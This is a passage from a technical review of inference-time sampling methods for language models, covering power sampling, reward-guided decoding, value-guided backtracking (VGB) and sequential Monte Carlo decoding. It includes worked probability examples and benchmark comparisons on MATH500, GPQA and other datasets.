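Selection every 64 tokens comes within a point of Power-SMC on MATH500 but trails it by 1.5 to 3.2 points on GPQA. Best-of-n is slightly ahead on GPQA and about three points behind on MATH500 for two of the three models. Plain selection therefore reproduces most of the gain, but Talwar and colleagues' conclusion that best-of-n matches or exceeds sharpening is too strong.

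Fine-tuning failed on the original Qwen2.5-7B because the model collapsed to very short answers. The target distribution favours such answers, since every extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number no greater than one. Suppose a short answer has probability e⁻²⁰, and there are e¹⁹⁰ long solutions with probability e⁻²⁰⁰ each. Together the long solutions are e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as the short answer. At α = 4, the short answer has weight e⁻⁸⁰ and all the long solutions together have only e⁻⁶¹⁰. Talwar and colleagues conclude that the inference-time samplers avoid this collapse because they fail to match the target distribution. The instruction-tuned models avoided it too, which the researchers attribute to chat training teaching them appropriate response lengths.

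### More probability on correct responses, worse answers

Many systems draw several responses and take the most common final answer. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) shows that a change to the distribution can make a single response more likely to be correct while making this vote less reliable. Suppose three lines of reasoning lead to the correct answer, with probabilities 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10, and one leads to a particular wrong answer with probability 0.22. Many other wrong answers share the remaining 0.38, each with a tiny probability. The correct answer wins a large vote by 0.40 to 0.22. At α = 4, its probability rises to 0.43, but the leading wrong answer rises to 0.57 and wins the vote, because the power applies to each line of reasoning before the probabilities for each answer are added.

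In one representative setting, Yang and colleagues found the same pattern when averaging over problems. The probability of a correct response rose from 0.433 to 0.464, while the correct answer's lead over the most likely wrong answer fell from 0.132 to −0.072.

A fixed α also moves the model by different amounts on different prompts. For α slightly above 1, the KL divergence from the base model is about (α − 1)²/2 times the variance of log p(y). The model therefore moves much further on a prompt whose responses vary widely in likelihood than on one whose responses are about equally likely. A fixed β has the same effect with any reward, since the KL divergence for a mild tilt is about the variance of the reward divided by 2β².

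To test the effect on accuracy, they drew eight responses per problem from each of three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. They compared a plain vote with one that weighted each response by p(y)³, as the power distribution with α = 4 requires. For programming tasks, they replaced the vote with a measure of similarity between responses. The weighted version did worse in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, including all six in mathematics and physics. The largest drop was from 34.1% to 15.7%, for Nemotron-4B on the LiveAoPSBench mathematics problems. Weighting still beat a single base-model response in seven of the nine combinations. It did worse than a single response in the other two, both with Nemotron, which suggests likelihood was a poor guide to correctness there.

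This design reweights eight base-model responses instead of drawing new samples from the power distribution. The eight may include none of the responses that dominate that distribution, and when probabilities are cubed, the most likely of the eight will often decide the vote alone. Yang and colleagues checked their weighting on 1,118 questions and found that it gave the same answer as repeated runs of Power-SMC 99.55% of the time. But they weighted the particles of a Power-SMC run, so their check provides little evidence about reweighting eight base-model responses. The experiment shows that extreme weighting by likelihood can ruin a vote, but how often a faithful sample from the power distribution would do so remains open.

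Their fix replaces log-probability with a response's rank among the responses to the same prompt, and stops increasing the weight near the top of the ranking. It beat the plain vote in five settings, tied in one, and scored at most one point lower in the rest. The fix is still a whole-response tilt, but a milder one with a bounded reward, so the failure is not evidence against global tilting in general.

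### Target, computation and sampler error

The published gains come partly from the target and partly from generating and comparing more text. Azizi and colleagues ran best-of-n with 64 candidates, the same number as their particle method, and chose among them by base-model likelihood. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, best-of-n scored 67.0%, compared with 71.5% for the particle method and 62.8% for a single low-temperature sample. About half of the particle method's advantage over low temperature therefore comes from having many candidates to choose from. Talwar and colleagues drew their candidates at low temperature and reached a similar 67.2% with best-of-n on the same model, while selection during generation closed nearly all of the gap.

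Using the computation for a vote can work even better. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Ji and colleagues report 78.9% for a plain vote over 16 responses, compared with 75.8% for their own method and 78.5% for GRPO. With Qwen2.5-7B, however, their method scored higher than the vote (70.8% to 67.0%).

Sampler error is easiest to see when two methods with the same target give different results. On HumanEval with Qwen2.5-32B, Ji and colleagues measured 56.7% accuracy for Metropolis–Hastings and 79.3% for their own sampler, both at α = 4. If both samplers matched the power distribution, their scores would differ only by chance, which on 164 tasks means a few points. At least one of them must therefore be far from that distribution, and neither score can be taken as the target's accuracy.

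Better exploration does seem to help, even with the same amount of computation. Zhou and colleagues point out that a random cut rarely revisits an early decision. If a model chooses its proof strategy at token 20 of 680, only about 3% of random cuts come early enough to change it. They instead cut where the model's uncertainty about the next token jumps, and report higher accuracy than with random cuts and, in most settings, than with best-of-n using a similar number of tokens. Theodoropoulos and colleagues run several chains with different values of α and let them exchange responses. With Qwen3-8B, this scored 1.0 to 3.5 points higher on four benchmarks than a single chain that generated as many tokens. It also beat the same number of chains without exchanges. These comparisons are evidence that the gains don't come only from extra computation, though a better search for likely text could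 produce the same gains without sampling from the target distribution.

The early results also depend on the model. Theodoropoulos and colleagues found that Karan and Du's sampler did worse than ordinary sampling on MATH500 with Qwen3-8B (82.2% against 83.9%) and on most of their benchmarks with the newer Qwen3.5-9B.

The fine-tuning experiment by Talwar and colleagues gives the most direct evidence about the power distribution itself, because it approximates that distribution without a search at decoding time. Compared with low-temperature sampling, fine-tuning raised one model's score by 3.0 points on MATH500 and 5.9 on GPQA. With a second model, it gained 1.9 points on MATH500 and lost 0.2 on GPQA, and it failed on the third. These results come from single training runs, and with 198 questions, the standard error of a GPQA score is more than three points. Nobody has yet shown that sampling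 accurately from the power distribution makes answers reliably better.

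## Scoring unfinished text, and how scoring errors accumulate

To sample exactly from a whole-response tilt, a decoder needs the value V(s) of every unfinished text s, and for a large language model nobody can compute it. Reward-guided decoding puts a trained scorer in its place. At each position the base model proposes its likeliest next tokens, often about ten. The scorer rates the text as extended by each of them, and the decoder adds the rating to the token's log-probability:

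score(x) = log p(x | s) + R(sx)/β

Here R(sx) is the rating of the text after adding token x. The decoder either takes the highest-scoring token or draws one with probability proportional to exp(score). The base model needs no further training.

The exact rule multiplies p(x | s) by V(sx). This decoder therefore follows the whole-response tilt if it samples and R(sx) equals β · log V(sx), up to a constant shared by all candidates, except that it ignores tokens the base model did not propose. How closely a real scorer matches this value depends on what its developers trained it to predict.

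### What the scorer learns

ARGS, a decoder that Khanov and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses an ordinary reward model. Developers train such a model on pairs of complete responses, of which people preferred one, and ARGS then applies it to unfinished text. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that this training leaves the scores of unfinished text arbitrary. The standard loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer response y to response y′ is

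P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y))).

The loss is computed only on complete responses, so two reward models that agree on those have the same loss even if they disagree on every prefix. For example, a model could score every prefix zero and give the whole reward at the last token. A decoder using that model would sample from the base model until the last token, as the naive per-token tilt does with any reward that arrives at the end.

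The theorem shows only what the loss permits, so it doesn't establish how trained networks score prefixes. A network has to give a prefix some score, and that score may still be informative.

Controlled Decoding, which Mudgal and colleagues published in the same year, samples continuations from the base model, rates the finished texts with a reward model, and trains the scorer to predict those ratings from the prefix. The scorer is a kind of value function for that base model, so a new base model needs new completions and another training run. The scorer is also inexact if it learns the average reward of the completions instead of the average of exp(r/β), which the exact rule requires. In the two-token A/B example, that substitution gave A a probability of 0.40 instead of 0.29.

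Rashid and colleagues train the reward model on prefixes of the preference data. If annotators preferred one response to another, the model is trained to score the first i tokens of the preferred response above the first i tokens of the other, for every i. The annotators compared only full responses, so each pair of prefixes takes its label from the full pair. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the difference between two prefix scores gives the probability that a response starting with one prefix is preferred to a response starting with the other.

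That is a sensible quantity, but it isn't the value function. Suppose the preference data in the A/B example consist of base-model responses, and people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with the true rewards. A response starting with A beats one starting with B 2/11 of the time if B ends well and 2/3 of the time if it ends badly. The average is 0.42, which is then the probability that the decoder chooses A. This is much better than the naive per-token tilt's 0.67, but it still undervalues B. A win probability can't exceed one however large the reward, so B's good ending counts for less than it does in an average of tilt weights.

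### A ratio of two tilted policies

Rashid and colleagues also work out what distribution their decoder follows. Tilting the base model's distribution over prefixes of i tokens gives

π_i(sx) = p(sx) · exp(R(sx)/β) / Z_i,

and tilting prefixes of i − 1 tokens gives π_{i−1}(s) in the same way. In the ratio π_i(sx)/π_{i−1}(s), everything except p(x | s) · exp(R(sx)/β) is the same for every x. The decoder's next-token probabilities are therefore proportional to this ratio.

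The numerator and denominator of this ratio come from two different distributions, whereas those of an ordinary conditional probability come from one. The two distributions can assign different probabilities to s, because adding up π_i(sx) over all x need not give π_{i−1}(s). The decoder therefore doesn't generally follow any single tilted policy. Rashid and colleagues accept this in exchange for fast decoding and argue that no prefix length yields a better policy than another. That argument is hard to accept because the annotators compared complete responses, so only the tilt over complete responses uses their judgments without an added assumption.

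The experiments compare this decoder, called PARGS, with the earlier decoders and with two fine-tuning methods, DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) and PPO (a standard reinforcement learning algorithm). GPT2-large summarized Reddit posts, and Zephyr-7B responded to general instructions from the UltraFeedback dataset. A separate reward model rated 100 outputs per method.

| Method | Reddit summaries | UltraFeedback |
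|---|---|---|
| Base model, top-k sampling | −0.11 | −0.18 |
| Controlled Decoding | 0.32 | −0.04 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | 0.01 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | 0.21 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 | 1.15 |
| DPO | 0.81 | −0.57 |
| PPO | 2.41 | – |

PARGS scores about the same as PPO on the summaries, where standard errors are between 0.2 and 0.33. ARGS does far better than the base model there, so its prefix scores were far from arbitrary in practice. ARGS always takes the top-scoring token while PARGS samples, so the fairer comparison with ARGS is a version of PARGS that also takes the top token, which scored 2.06.

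PARGS had mixed results against DPO. GPT-4, as judge, preferred PARGS to DPO in 59% of summaries and 65% of UltraFeedback answers. But DPO scored below the untuned base model on UltraFeedback, so beating it there is weak evidence. In a dialogue task with Llama-2-7b, GPT-4 preferred PARGS in only 27% of comparisons and called 14% ties. Average reward also depends on how strongly each method tilts, so a higher score doesn't mean a decoder follows the whole-response tilt more closely.

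Scoring ten candidates per token adds relatively little computation if the scorer is small compared with the base model. Rashid and colleagues estimate that it adds 0.47 times the base model's computation for Llama-2-7b and 4.3 times for the much smaller GPT2-large. Best-of-10 adds nine times the base model's computation, whatever the model.

### How small errors grow with length

Even a scorer with the right target will make errors. Rohatgi and colleagues study a decoder that samples each token in proportion to p(x | s) · V̂(sx), where the learned estimate V̂ is always within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value V.

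Their first example has three letters, *a*, *b* and *c*, which the base model produces with equal probability. A response has tilt weight 1 if it contains no *c* and 0 if it does, so the target is uniform over strings of *a* and *b*. The scorer is exact except that it overrates every valid prefix ending in *a* by a factor of 1 + ε. The decoder then chooses *a* with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε), which is about 1/2 + ε/4.

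Over T letters, the expected number of a's is too high by about εT/4. The standard deviation of that number under the target is √T/2, so the shift is about ε√T/2 standard deviations, which grows with length even though the scorer gets no worse. Total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, grows in proportion to ε√T until it approaches its maximum of 1. With ε = 0.1, it is about 0.19 after 100 letters, 0.55 after 1,000 and 0.98 after 10,000. At 10,000 letters the two distributions hardly overlap, but every string the decoder produces is still valid, so checking only the reward would not reveal the error.

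Other errors can do more damage. For this decoder, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the KL divergence from the target is at most 2T · log(1 + ε), a bound proportional to length.

In the second example, the scorer lags one token behind, and the KL divergence from the target grows linearly. The tokens are the independent 0s and 1s of the earlier test case, where 1 has probability 50% under the base model and 73% under the target. The scorer gives each text the true value of the text one token earlier, so both candidates for the next token receive the same score and the decoder samples from the base model. Every score is within a factor of two of the true value, but the divergence is 0.12 nats per token, or 12 nats after 100 tokens.

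The late score does contain the missing information. It reveals whether the previous token was good, but by then the decoder has moved on.

### Consistent value functions

These failures need scores that contradict one another. The true value of a text is the average value of its one-token extensions, weighted by the base model:

V(s) = Σ p(x | s) · V(sx)

If V̂ satisfies this equation at every prefix, it is the exact value function of some other tilt, and Rohatgi and colleagues call it consistent. The decoder's normalizer at s is then V̂(s), and the intermediate values cancel along a response, as they do for the exact rule. The decoder therefore samples each complete response y with probability proportional to p(y) · V̂(y), and errors at intermediate texts have no separate effect. If the scores of complete responses and of the empty text are within a factor of 1 + ε of their exact values,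 each response's probability is wrong by at most a factor of (1 + ε)², whatever its length.

The three-letter scorer breaks the equation. The scores of any valid text's extensions average 1 + ε/2 times the text's true value, but the scorer gives the text itself 1 + ε times that value if it ends in a, and exactly that value otherwise. Regression on sampled completions does not rule out such conflicts. A scorer built from the ratio of a fine-tuned model's probabilities to the base model's is automatically consistent, because each model's next-token probabilities sum to one. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this explains why such implicit value functions have seemed to guide decoding better than explicit ones.

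Consistency stops the decoder from amplifying errors, but it doesn't make the scorer accurate. The implicit score of a complete response is a product of T ratios, so small errors in each ratio can still multiply into a large error in the score. The guarantee assumes that the error in the score is not large.

### VGB, a decoder that can delete

Rohatgi and colleagues' remedy for inconsistent scores is to let the decoder go back. Their algorithm, VGB, starts from the empty text and repeats one operation many times:

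1. With probability 1/2, leave the text unchanged. The proof needs these pauses, which prevent the walk from alternating between odd and even lengths.
2. Otherwise, give each possible next token x the weight p(x | s) · V̂(sx), and give deletion of the last token the weight V̂(s).
3. Choose one of these moves with probability proportional to its weight. The empty text can only grow, and a complete response can only shrink.

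After a fixed number of repetitions VGB returns the text if it is complete and starts again if it isn't.

With the late scorer, the weights for adding a token after a 1 total 1.46 times the weight for deletion, so when VGB moves, it deletes with probability 0.41. After a 0, the ratio is 0.54 and the probability of deletion is 0.65. VGB therefore removes bad tokens more often than good ones, using a score that arrives one token too late for ordinary decoding.

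VGB walks on a tree of texts in which a link joins each text to its one-token extensions. The link between s and sx has weight p(sx) · V̂(sx). At each step, VGB follows a link with probability proportional to its weight, so in the long run it visits each text in proportion to the total weight of that text's links. A complete response has only one link, to the text one token shorter. If VGB uses the true reward there, that link has weight p(y) · exp(r(y)/β), so the long-run distribution among complete responses is exactly the whole-response tilt. Errors at the intermediate texts then affect only how long the walk takes to reach that distribution. Sinclair and Jerrum devised the original version of this walk in 1989 to turn approximate counting into approximate sampling.

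### What the guarantee requires

The main theorem makes two assumptions. VGB must know the true reward of every complete response, and every intermediate score must be within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value. The number of steps needed to come within total variation distance δ of the target is then, up to logarithmic factors in T,

T² · (1 + ε)⁴ · log(1/δ).

The number of moves grows as T² because the walk goes back and forth. With exact scores, the weights for adding a token sum to the weight for deleting one, so the text is equally likely to grow or shrink, and such a walk needs on the order of T² moves to cover a distance of T. For a response of 1,000 tokens, this is a million moves, ignoring constant factors, compared with 1,000 for ordinary decoding. A run may also end on an unfinished text. The guaranteed chance of ending on a complete one is only 1/(8(1 + ε)T), so repeating runs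 until one succeeds raises the total to about T³, though a change to the walk brings it back to T².

Each move requires scoring every token in the vocabulary. If the moves add blocks of text instead of tokens, they cannot all be listed, and the computation needed to draw one depends on the largest per-action density ratio. A polynomial number of steps is still far below the worst case for rejection sampling of complete responses, which is exponential in response length.

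Knowing the final reward exactly is plausible when a program can check the answer, but less so when the goal is to please people. If a learned reward model scores the finished response, VGB converges to the tilt for that model, including its mistakes. For this case, Rohatgi and colleagues prove a weaker result that only requires the errors to be small on average over texts from the target distribution. With about T⁵ · (1 + ε)⁶/δ⁴ steps, VGB gives nearly every response that the target would produce at least a fraction δ/(48T(1 + ε)²) of its target probability. This guarantees that good responses can appear, so best-of-n on top of VGB can find them, but it doesn't guarantee the right distribution.

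Ordinary training does not ensure even the average condition. Developers usually minimize squared error on base-model completions, and that error can be tiny while the scorer is useless. Suppose exactly one string of 40 bits has a reward and the scorer returns zero for every prefix up to halfway. Its error never exceeds about one in a million, but a decoder would need about a million guesses before it saw a nonzero score. A strong tilt also leads to texts that the base model rarely writes, and even a large error on those texts adds little to an average over base-model completions.

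### Experiments with VGB

The practical version of VGB stops at the first complete response instead of running for a fixed number of steps. This saves time but can bias the output, so the experiments test an approximation of the algorithm in the theorem.

In one synthetic task, the last bit in each group of four or five was the parity of the bits before it, and a response was valid only if all these last bits were 0. Each group's outcome was therefore fixed one position before its last bit appeared. During training, the networks learned to score the last bit long before they learned to score the position before it, so for a while their scores reflected the outcome one position late. In that period, an ordinary decoder gets each group right about half the time, so it gets ten groups right about once in a thousand attempts. After the earliest stages of training, VGB found valid responses faster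 than the ordinary decoder, and its advantage grew with length.

The main language-model test uses the Dyck grammar, whose strings are correctly nested brackets. Rohatgi and colleagues trained a small transformer on strings of 32 brackets in which square brackets were four times as common as round ones. They had it complete a string that began with 16 round brackets. They trained the scorer on 10,000 completions, and the decoders in this comparison had no access to the true reward.

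| Method | Correct | Distinct correct answers in 3,000 | Steps per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Token-by-token decoding with the scorer | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |

Momentum makes the walk more likely to keep moving in the same direction. Choosing the highest-scoring of several candidates at each position could match VGB's accuracy, but with much less variety.

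A second test measured how closely the decoders matched the target distribution on 12 such prefixes, now with true rewards at the end. VGB's error, measured by the positions of the opening brackets, was lower than that of token-by-token decoding on all 12, averaging 0.25 against 0.39. VGB with momentum lost this advantage. The simplest way to sample from the exact target is to draw base-model completions until one is correct. On these short strings, that took an average of 604 steps per answer, only about 45% more than VGB's 416.

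In the Python test, Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a function that appends an item to a list. Both guided decoders produced only valid tests because they used true rewards at the end. VGB matched the target's distribution of list lengths better than the other decoder, with an error of 69.8 against 92.2, a gap of about two standard errors. The mix of object types and the share of distinct tests (37.4% against 37.0%) were similar. In a separate comparison of accuracy, VGB's advantage disappeared when the scorer used only the model's internal state at the last token instead of an average over the response so far. The late-score example suggests why the scorer's features matter, since backtracking helps only if later scores reveal earlier mistakes.

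Backtracking can also help without a trained scorer. Rohatgi and colleagues asked the same Qwen model for a sentence without the letter "e" and used a rule that rejects any prefix containing one. Decoders for constrained text commonly apply such a rule at each token, without considering whether a permitted token can lead to sensible text. One sentence produced this way mentioned "two hamburgars". Under the same rule, VGB produced sentences that GPT-4o-mini rated as more coherent.

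### Follow-up work in 2026

VGB can only delete from the end, so correcting an early mistake means deleting everything after it. In *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model*, Jeon, Vuong and Tao (2026) remove this restriction for models that start with every token hidden and reveal tokens in any order. Their walk can hide or reveal a token at any position, and it is more likely to hide tokens whose removal raises the estimated value.

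Copying VGB's weights would fail. A 20-token text has one set of positions with everything revealed but 184,756 sets with exactly ten revealed, so the walk would spend nearly all its time on half-finished texts. Jeon and colleagues rescale the weights by the number of revealed tokens and prove that, under the same kind of assumptions about the scorer and the final reward, the corrected walk needs a number of steps quadratic in length. When repairing faulty bracket strings, the corrected walk reached near-perfect accuracy with substantially fewer moves than VGB. For Sudoku, they used a scorer that only checks whether a partial grid has broken a rule. This scorer can approve a grid that has no solution, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the walk still performed well.

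*Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) extends the idea to continuous data, where the sampler repeatedly adds noise to a sample and removes it. In a test that kept the target fixed while scoring error increased, the method recovered the target about equally well at every error level but needed more rounds when the errors were larger. Methods that guided the sample directly, or carried a finite set of candidates forward in parallel, did not remove the distortion caused by large errors.

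## Sequential Monte Carlo decoding and early loss of alternatives

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) decoding generates several partial responses, called particles, in parallel. It copies those that score well and drops those that score badly, but it doesn't delete text within a response, as VGB does to repair scoring errors. Power-SMC, from the experiments on power sampling, is an SMC decoder.

### Four particles

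The algorithm repeats three operations.

1. Extend. Each particle draws its next token or step, usually from the base model.
2. Weight. The decoder multiplies each particle's weight by a factor that depends on its new score.
3. Resample. The decoder draws N particles from the current N, with replacement and in proportion to weight, then sets every weight to 1/N.

Resampling at every step is optional. The decoder in *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) waits until the effective sample size (ESS) falls below a threshold, often N/2. With normalized weights w₁ to w_N,

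ESS = 1 / (w₁² + w₂² + … + w_N²).

It is N when all weights are equal and 1 when a single particle has all the weight.

In the two-token A/B example, the exact values are 2 for A, 5 for B and 3.5 for the empty text, and B's two equally likely endings have tilt weights 9 and 1. Suppose two of four particles draw A and two draw B. The decoder multiplies each particle's weight by the particle's new value divided by its old one, which is 2/3.5 for A and 5/3.5 for B. Suppose one B particle then draws the ending with weight 9 and the other draws the ending with weight 1. Their factors at this second token are 9/5 and 1/5, while the A particles get a factor of 1 because their value does not change.

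| Particle | Normalized weight after token 1 | After token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| A | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| B, then high reward | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| B, then no reward | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| *ESS* | 3.4 | 2.2 |

If the decoder now samples one particle according to these weights, it returns A with probability 0.29, the high-reward ending with probability 0.64 and the other ending with probability 0.07. These probabilities match the whole-response tilt exactly only because the four particles happened to split in the same proportions as the base model's probabilities.

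The ESS stayed above N/2 = 2, so a decoder with that threshold would not have resampled. If it had resampled after the first token, each A particle would have received 0.57 copies on average and each B particle 1.43. Resampling saves a lot of computation in a long response, since extending a particle with a negligible weight takes as much computation as extending any other.

### Scores that cancel

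The factors in the example were ratios of values. Let V̂ be any positive score for unfinished text, however inaccurate, and let the last factor use the true tilt weight. With s_t again the text before token t, the product of the factors along a response is

V̂(s₂)/V̂(s₁) · V̂(s₃)/V̂(s₂) · … · exp(r(y)/β)/V̂(s_T) = exp(r(y)/β) / V̂(s₁).

Each intermediate score appears in the product once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so it cancels. This leaves the response's tilt weight divided by the score of the empty text, which is the same for all responses. The weights therefore target the whole-response tilt whatever the intermediate scores are.

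Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues use this scheme in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024). They call the intermediate scores twist functions, train them to predict the remaining tilt weight, and prove that the best twist is the value function V, up to a constant.

Suppose a scorer rates A at 9 and B at 1. After the first token, the four particles have weights 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05, which are badly wrong. At the second token, the decoder multiplies each A particle's weight by 2/9 and the two B particles' weights by 9 and 1. If it has not resampled in between, the weights are again in the ratio 2 : 2 : 9 : 1, because the bad scores cancel out.

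A decoder can also use the scores when it extends a particle. Zhao and colleagues show that the weights at each step vary least if the decoder draws the next token in proportion to p(x | s) · V̂(sx), as reward-guided decoding does when it samples. The weight must then correct for the fact that the token no longer comes from the base model, and before the last token the factor becomes

Σ p(x | s) · V̂(sx) / V̂(s).

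This equals 1 everywhere if V̂ is consistent in Rohatgi and colleagues' sense. The weights therefore correct for the inconsistencies between scores that make single-path decoding drift. Extending particles with the plain base model also works, but Zhao and colleagues warn that it may require many particles.

### Scores that pile up

Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025), in *Rollout Roulette*, apply SMC to mathematical reasoning with a process reward model. They treat each score r̂, between 0 and 1, as the probability that a judge accepts the solution at that step, and they condition on acceptance at every step. Their target is proportional to

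p(y) · r̂₁ · r̂₂ · … · r̂_T,

where r̂_t is the score after step t. Each step multiplies the weight by a fresh score and nothing cancels.

This is a sensible target if each score judges only the newest step, given that the earlier ones were right. The product is then the probability that every step is right. But many process reward models judge the whole solution so far, and in a comparison on 100 problems, Puri and colleagues got the best results by asking for exactly that kind of score. Multiplying such scores counts the same evidence repeatedly. If a solution's score stays at c for T steps, its weight is

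c^T = exp(T · log c),

which is a tilt with reward log c and β = 1/T. The tilt gets stronger as the solution gets longer. Take one solution that always scores 0.9 and another that always scores 0.6. After one step the first has 1.5 times the weight of the second, and after 20 steps it has about 3,300 times the weight. With ratios of scores, it would still be 1.5 times.

The published algorithm differs slightly from this target because it resamples after every step in proportion to exp(r̂) instead of r̂. The weights of the same two solutions then differ by a factor of 1.35 after one step and about 400 after 20.

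Puri and colleagues argue that sampling is more robust to a flawed reward model than search is, because search looks for the single highest-scoring solution while sampling relies on the scores only in part. On MATH500, with a budget of 64 responses, their particle filter scored 59.6% with Llama-3.2-1B, compared with 46.6% for best-of-n. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it scored 87.0%, compared with 83.0% for best-of-n. The argument seems weaker for long solutions, though, because the scores' influence on the target distribution grows with every step.

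### How a population loses its alternatives

Three different things go wrong in practice, and they have different cures.

Particle degeneracy occurs when a few particles hold nearly all the weight. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (Giannone, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of four particles with weights 0.96, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01. The effective sample size (ESS) is 1.08, and the decoder uses three quarters of its computation on three particles that together hold 4% of the weight.

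Resampling fixes degeneracy by copying particles, but this loses ancestry, a problem often called particle impoverishment. With those four weights and independent draws, there is an 85% chance that all four new particles are copies of the first. The copies can continue differently, but they share all the text generated so far, which the decoder never revisits.

The ESS doesn't register this loss, because resampling makes all weights equal and so resets it to N. In *Keep the Lineages Alive* (Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) the researchers calculate how much is lost even when all the weights were equal to begin with. With independent draws, the expected number of survivors is

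N · (1 − (1 − 1/N)^N),

which is 10.3 out of 16. The other 5.7 disappear by chance alone. If a decoder keeps resampling equally weighted particles this way, it takes roughly 2(N − 1) rounds on average until they all descend from one ancestor, or about 30 rounds for 16 particles. Real weights are unequal, which speeds this up and helps explain why so few distinct prefixes were left in Talwar and colleagues' test of Power-SMC.

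The third problem is committing to a prefix too soon because an early score was wrong. This can happen even when the ESS is above the usual threshold. In the A/B example with the bad scorer, the ESS after the first token is 2.4, which is high enough to pass, but a decoder that resamples at every step will draw each new particle from A with probability 0.9. If no B particle survives, the corrective factors of 9 and 1 can't bring B back.

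The table shows this case for different numbers of particles. Half of the particles start with A. The decoder resamples once, after the first token, using independent draws. At the end it returns one particle, chosen at random with probability proportional to its weight.

| Particles | Chance that no B survives | Probability of returning A |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
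| 16 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| 32 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.29 |

A single-path decoder that sampled with these scores would return A with probability 0.90. Adding particles moves SMC's output distribution from the scorer's preference towards the true target, but with 2 to 32 particles, the range in common use, it is still between the two. Even with 32 particles, when B almost always survives, SMC returns A about a third more often than it should.

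As the number of particles grows, SMC converges to the target its weights define. Telescoping weights define the whole-response tilt, while repeated scores define the distribution that sharpens with length. With repeated scores, adding particles brings the decoder closer to that sharpened distribution but doesn't make the distribution milder. Zhao and colleagues prove that, for any number of particles, the product of the average weights at each step is an unbiased estimate of the normalizer Z. Because unbiasedness concerns the average over many runs, it doesn't guarantee that the response from any one run is a faithful sample.

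### Evidence that early scores are overconfident

Giannone and colleagues took 1,000-token partial solutions to 128 MATH500 problems and sampled completions to estimate how often each would end in a correct answer. The process reward model's scores were consistently higher than these estimates, and the gap was larger with a weaker reward model.

Overrating is harmless if it affects all particles equally, because a common factor cancels when the decoder normalizes the weights. It does damage when scores differ widely before there is evidence to tell the solutions apart. Their plots for two sets of problems from the AIME, a competition for American high-school students, show the variance of the weights rising quickly over the first 50 steps. They also find that runs with a higher ESS solve more problems. That correlation is weaker evidence, since on an easy problem most particles would do well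 and score alike, which would raise both the ESS and the chance of solving the problem.

How quickly a decoder loses alternatives also depends on how it turns scores into weights. Ahmadi and colleagues show that if the largest weight is at most ρ times the smallest, the ESS is at least 4ρN/(ρ + 1)². Under Puri and colleagues' exponential rule, scores between 0 and 1 give weights that differ by at most a factor of e, so the ESS can't fall below 0.79N at any one resampling. Giannone and colleagues' algorithm takes the logarithm of the score before exponentiating, so the weight is proportional to the score. A particle scored 0.96 then has 96 times the weight of one scored 0.01. Proportional weights can therefore cause a sudden collapse, while the exponential rule loses alternatives more gradually by resampling at every step.

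### Entropic particle filtering

The method that Giannone and colleagues propose flattens the weights when the population is about to collapse. Let r be the logarithm of a particle's score, and let the resampling weight be proportional to exp(r/β). Ordinary particle filtering uses β = 1. Entropic annealing sets

β = max(1, (N/ESS) · (1 − t/T)),

where t is the current step and T is the maximum number of steps. (Their own β is the reciprocal of this one.) In the experiments the rule applies only in the first half of a run, and only when the ESS is at or below N/2.

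If the weights are 0.96, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01 a tenth of the way through a run, N/ESS is 3.7 and β is 3.3. The new weights are 0.55, 0.14, 0.17 and 0.14, and the ESS rises from 1.08 to 2.7. The method also replaces independent draws with systematic resampling, which uses one random number to place N evenly spaced picks and gives a particle with weight w Nw copies, rounded up or down. The leading particle gets two or three copies instead of three or four.

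An optional addition, look-ahead modulation, has each particle write one further step. If the reward model gives that extra step a score of r̃, the resampling weight becomes

aᵢ = wᵢ · r̃ᵢ,

again normalized over the particles. The decoder then discards the extra step. This is a rough, one-sample stand-in for the future correction that the exact rule requires, and it looks only one step ahead.

Annealing and look-ahead both change the target distribution. With telescoping weights, a decoder could later undo any earlier flattening. Here each step uses fresh scores, so annealing permanently reduces the influence of early scores. Look-ahead multiplies in another score. Some of the gain may therefore come from sampling a different, milder target rather than from sampling the original one better.

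The main comparison used random subsets of 128 problems from each of four mathematics benchmarks. The table gives accuracy in percent for two Qwen2.5 models. PF is ordinary particle filtering, and ePF is the entropic version.

| Benchmark | 1.5B, PF | 1.5B, ePF | 7B, PF | 7B, ePF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.75 | 93.75 | 96.20 | 95.80 |
| MATH500 | 60.15 | 66.42 | 70.31 | 71.09 |
| DeepMath | 22.65 | 25.00 | 34.37 | 35.93 |
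| OmniMath | 8.59 | 10.15 | 10.15 | 10.93 |

The gain on MATH500 with the smaller model is eight problems. It was not due to a lucky run, since averaging over three runs gives nearly the same gain, from 60.28% to 66.31%. However, choosing only 128 problems gives each score a standard error of about four points. The other gains are between one and three problems. On GSM8K, the easiest set, the results are a tie and a small loss.

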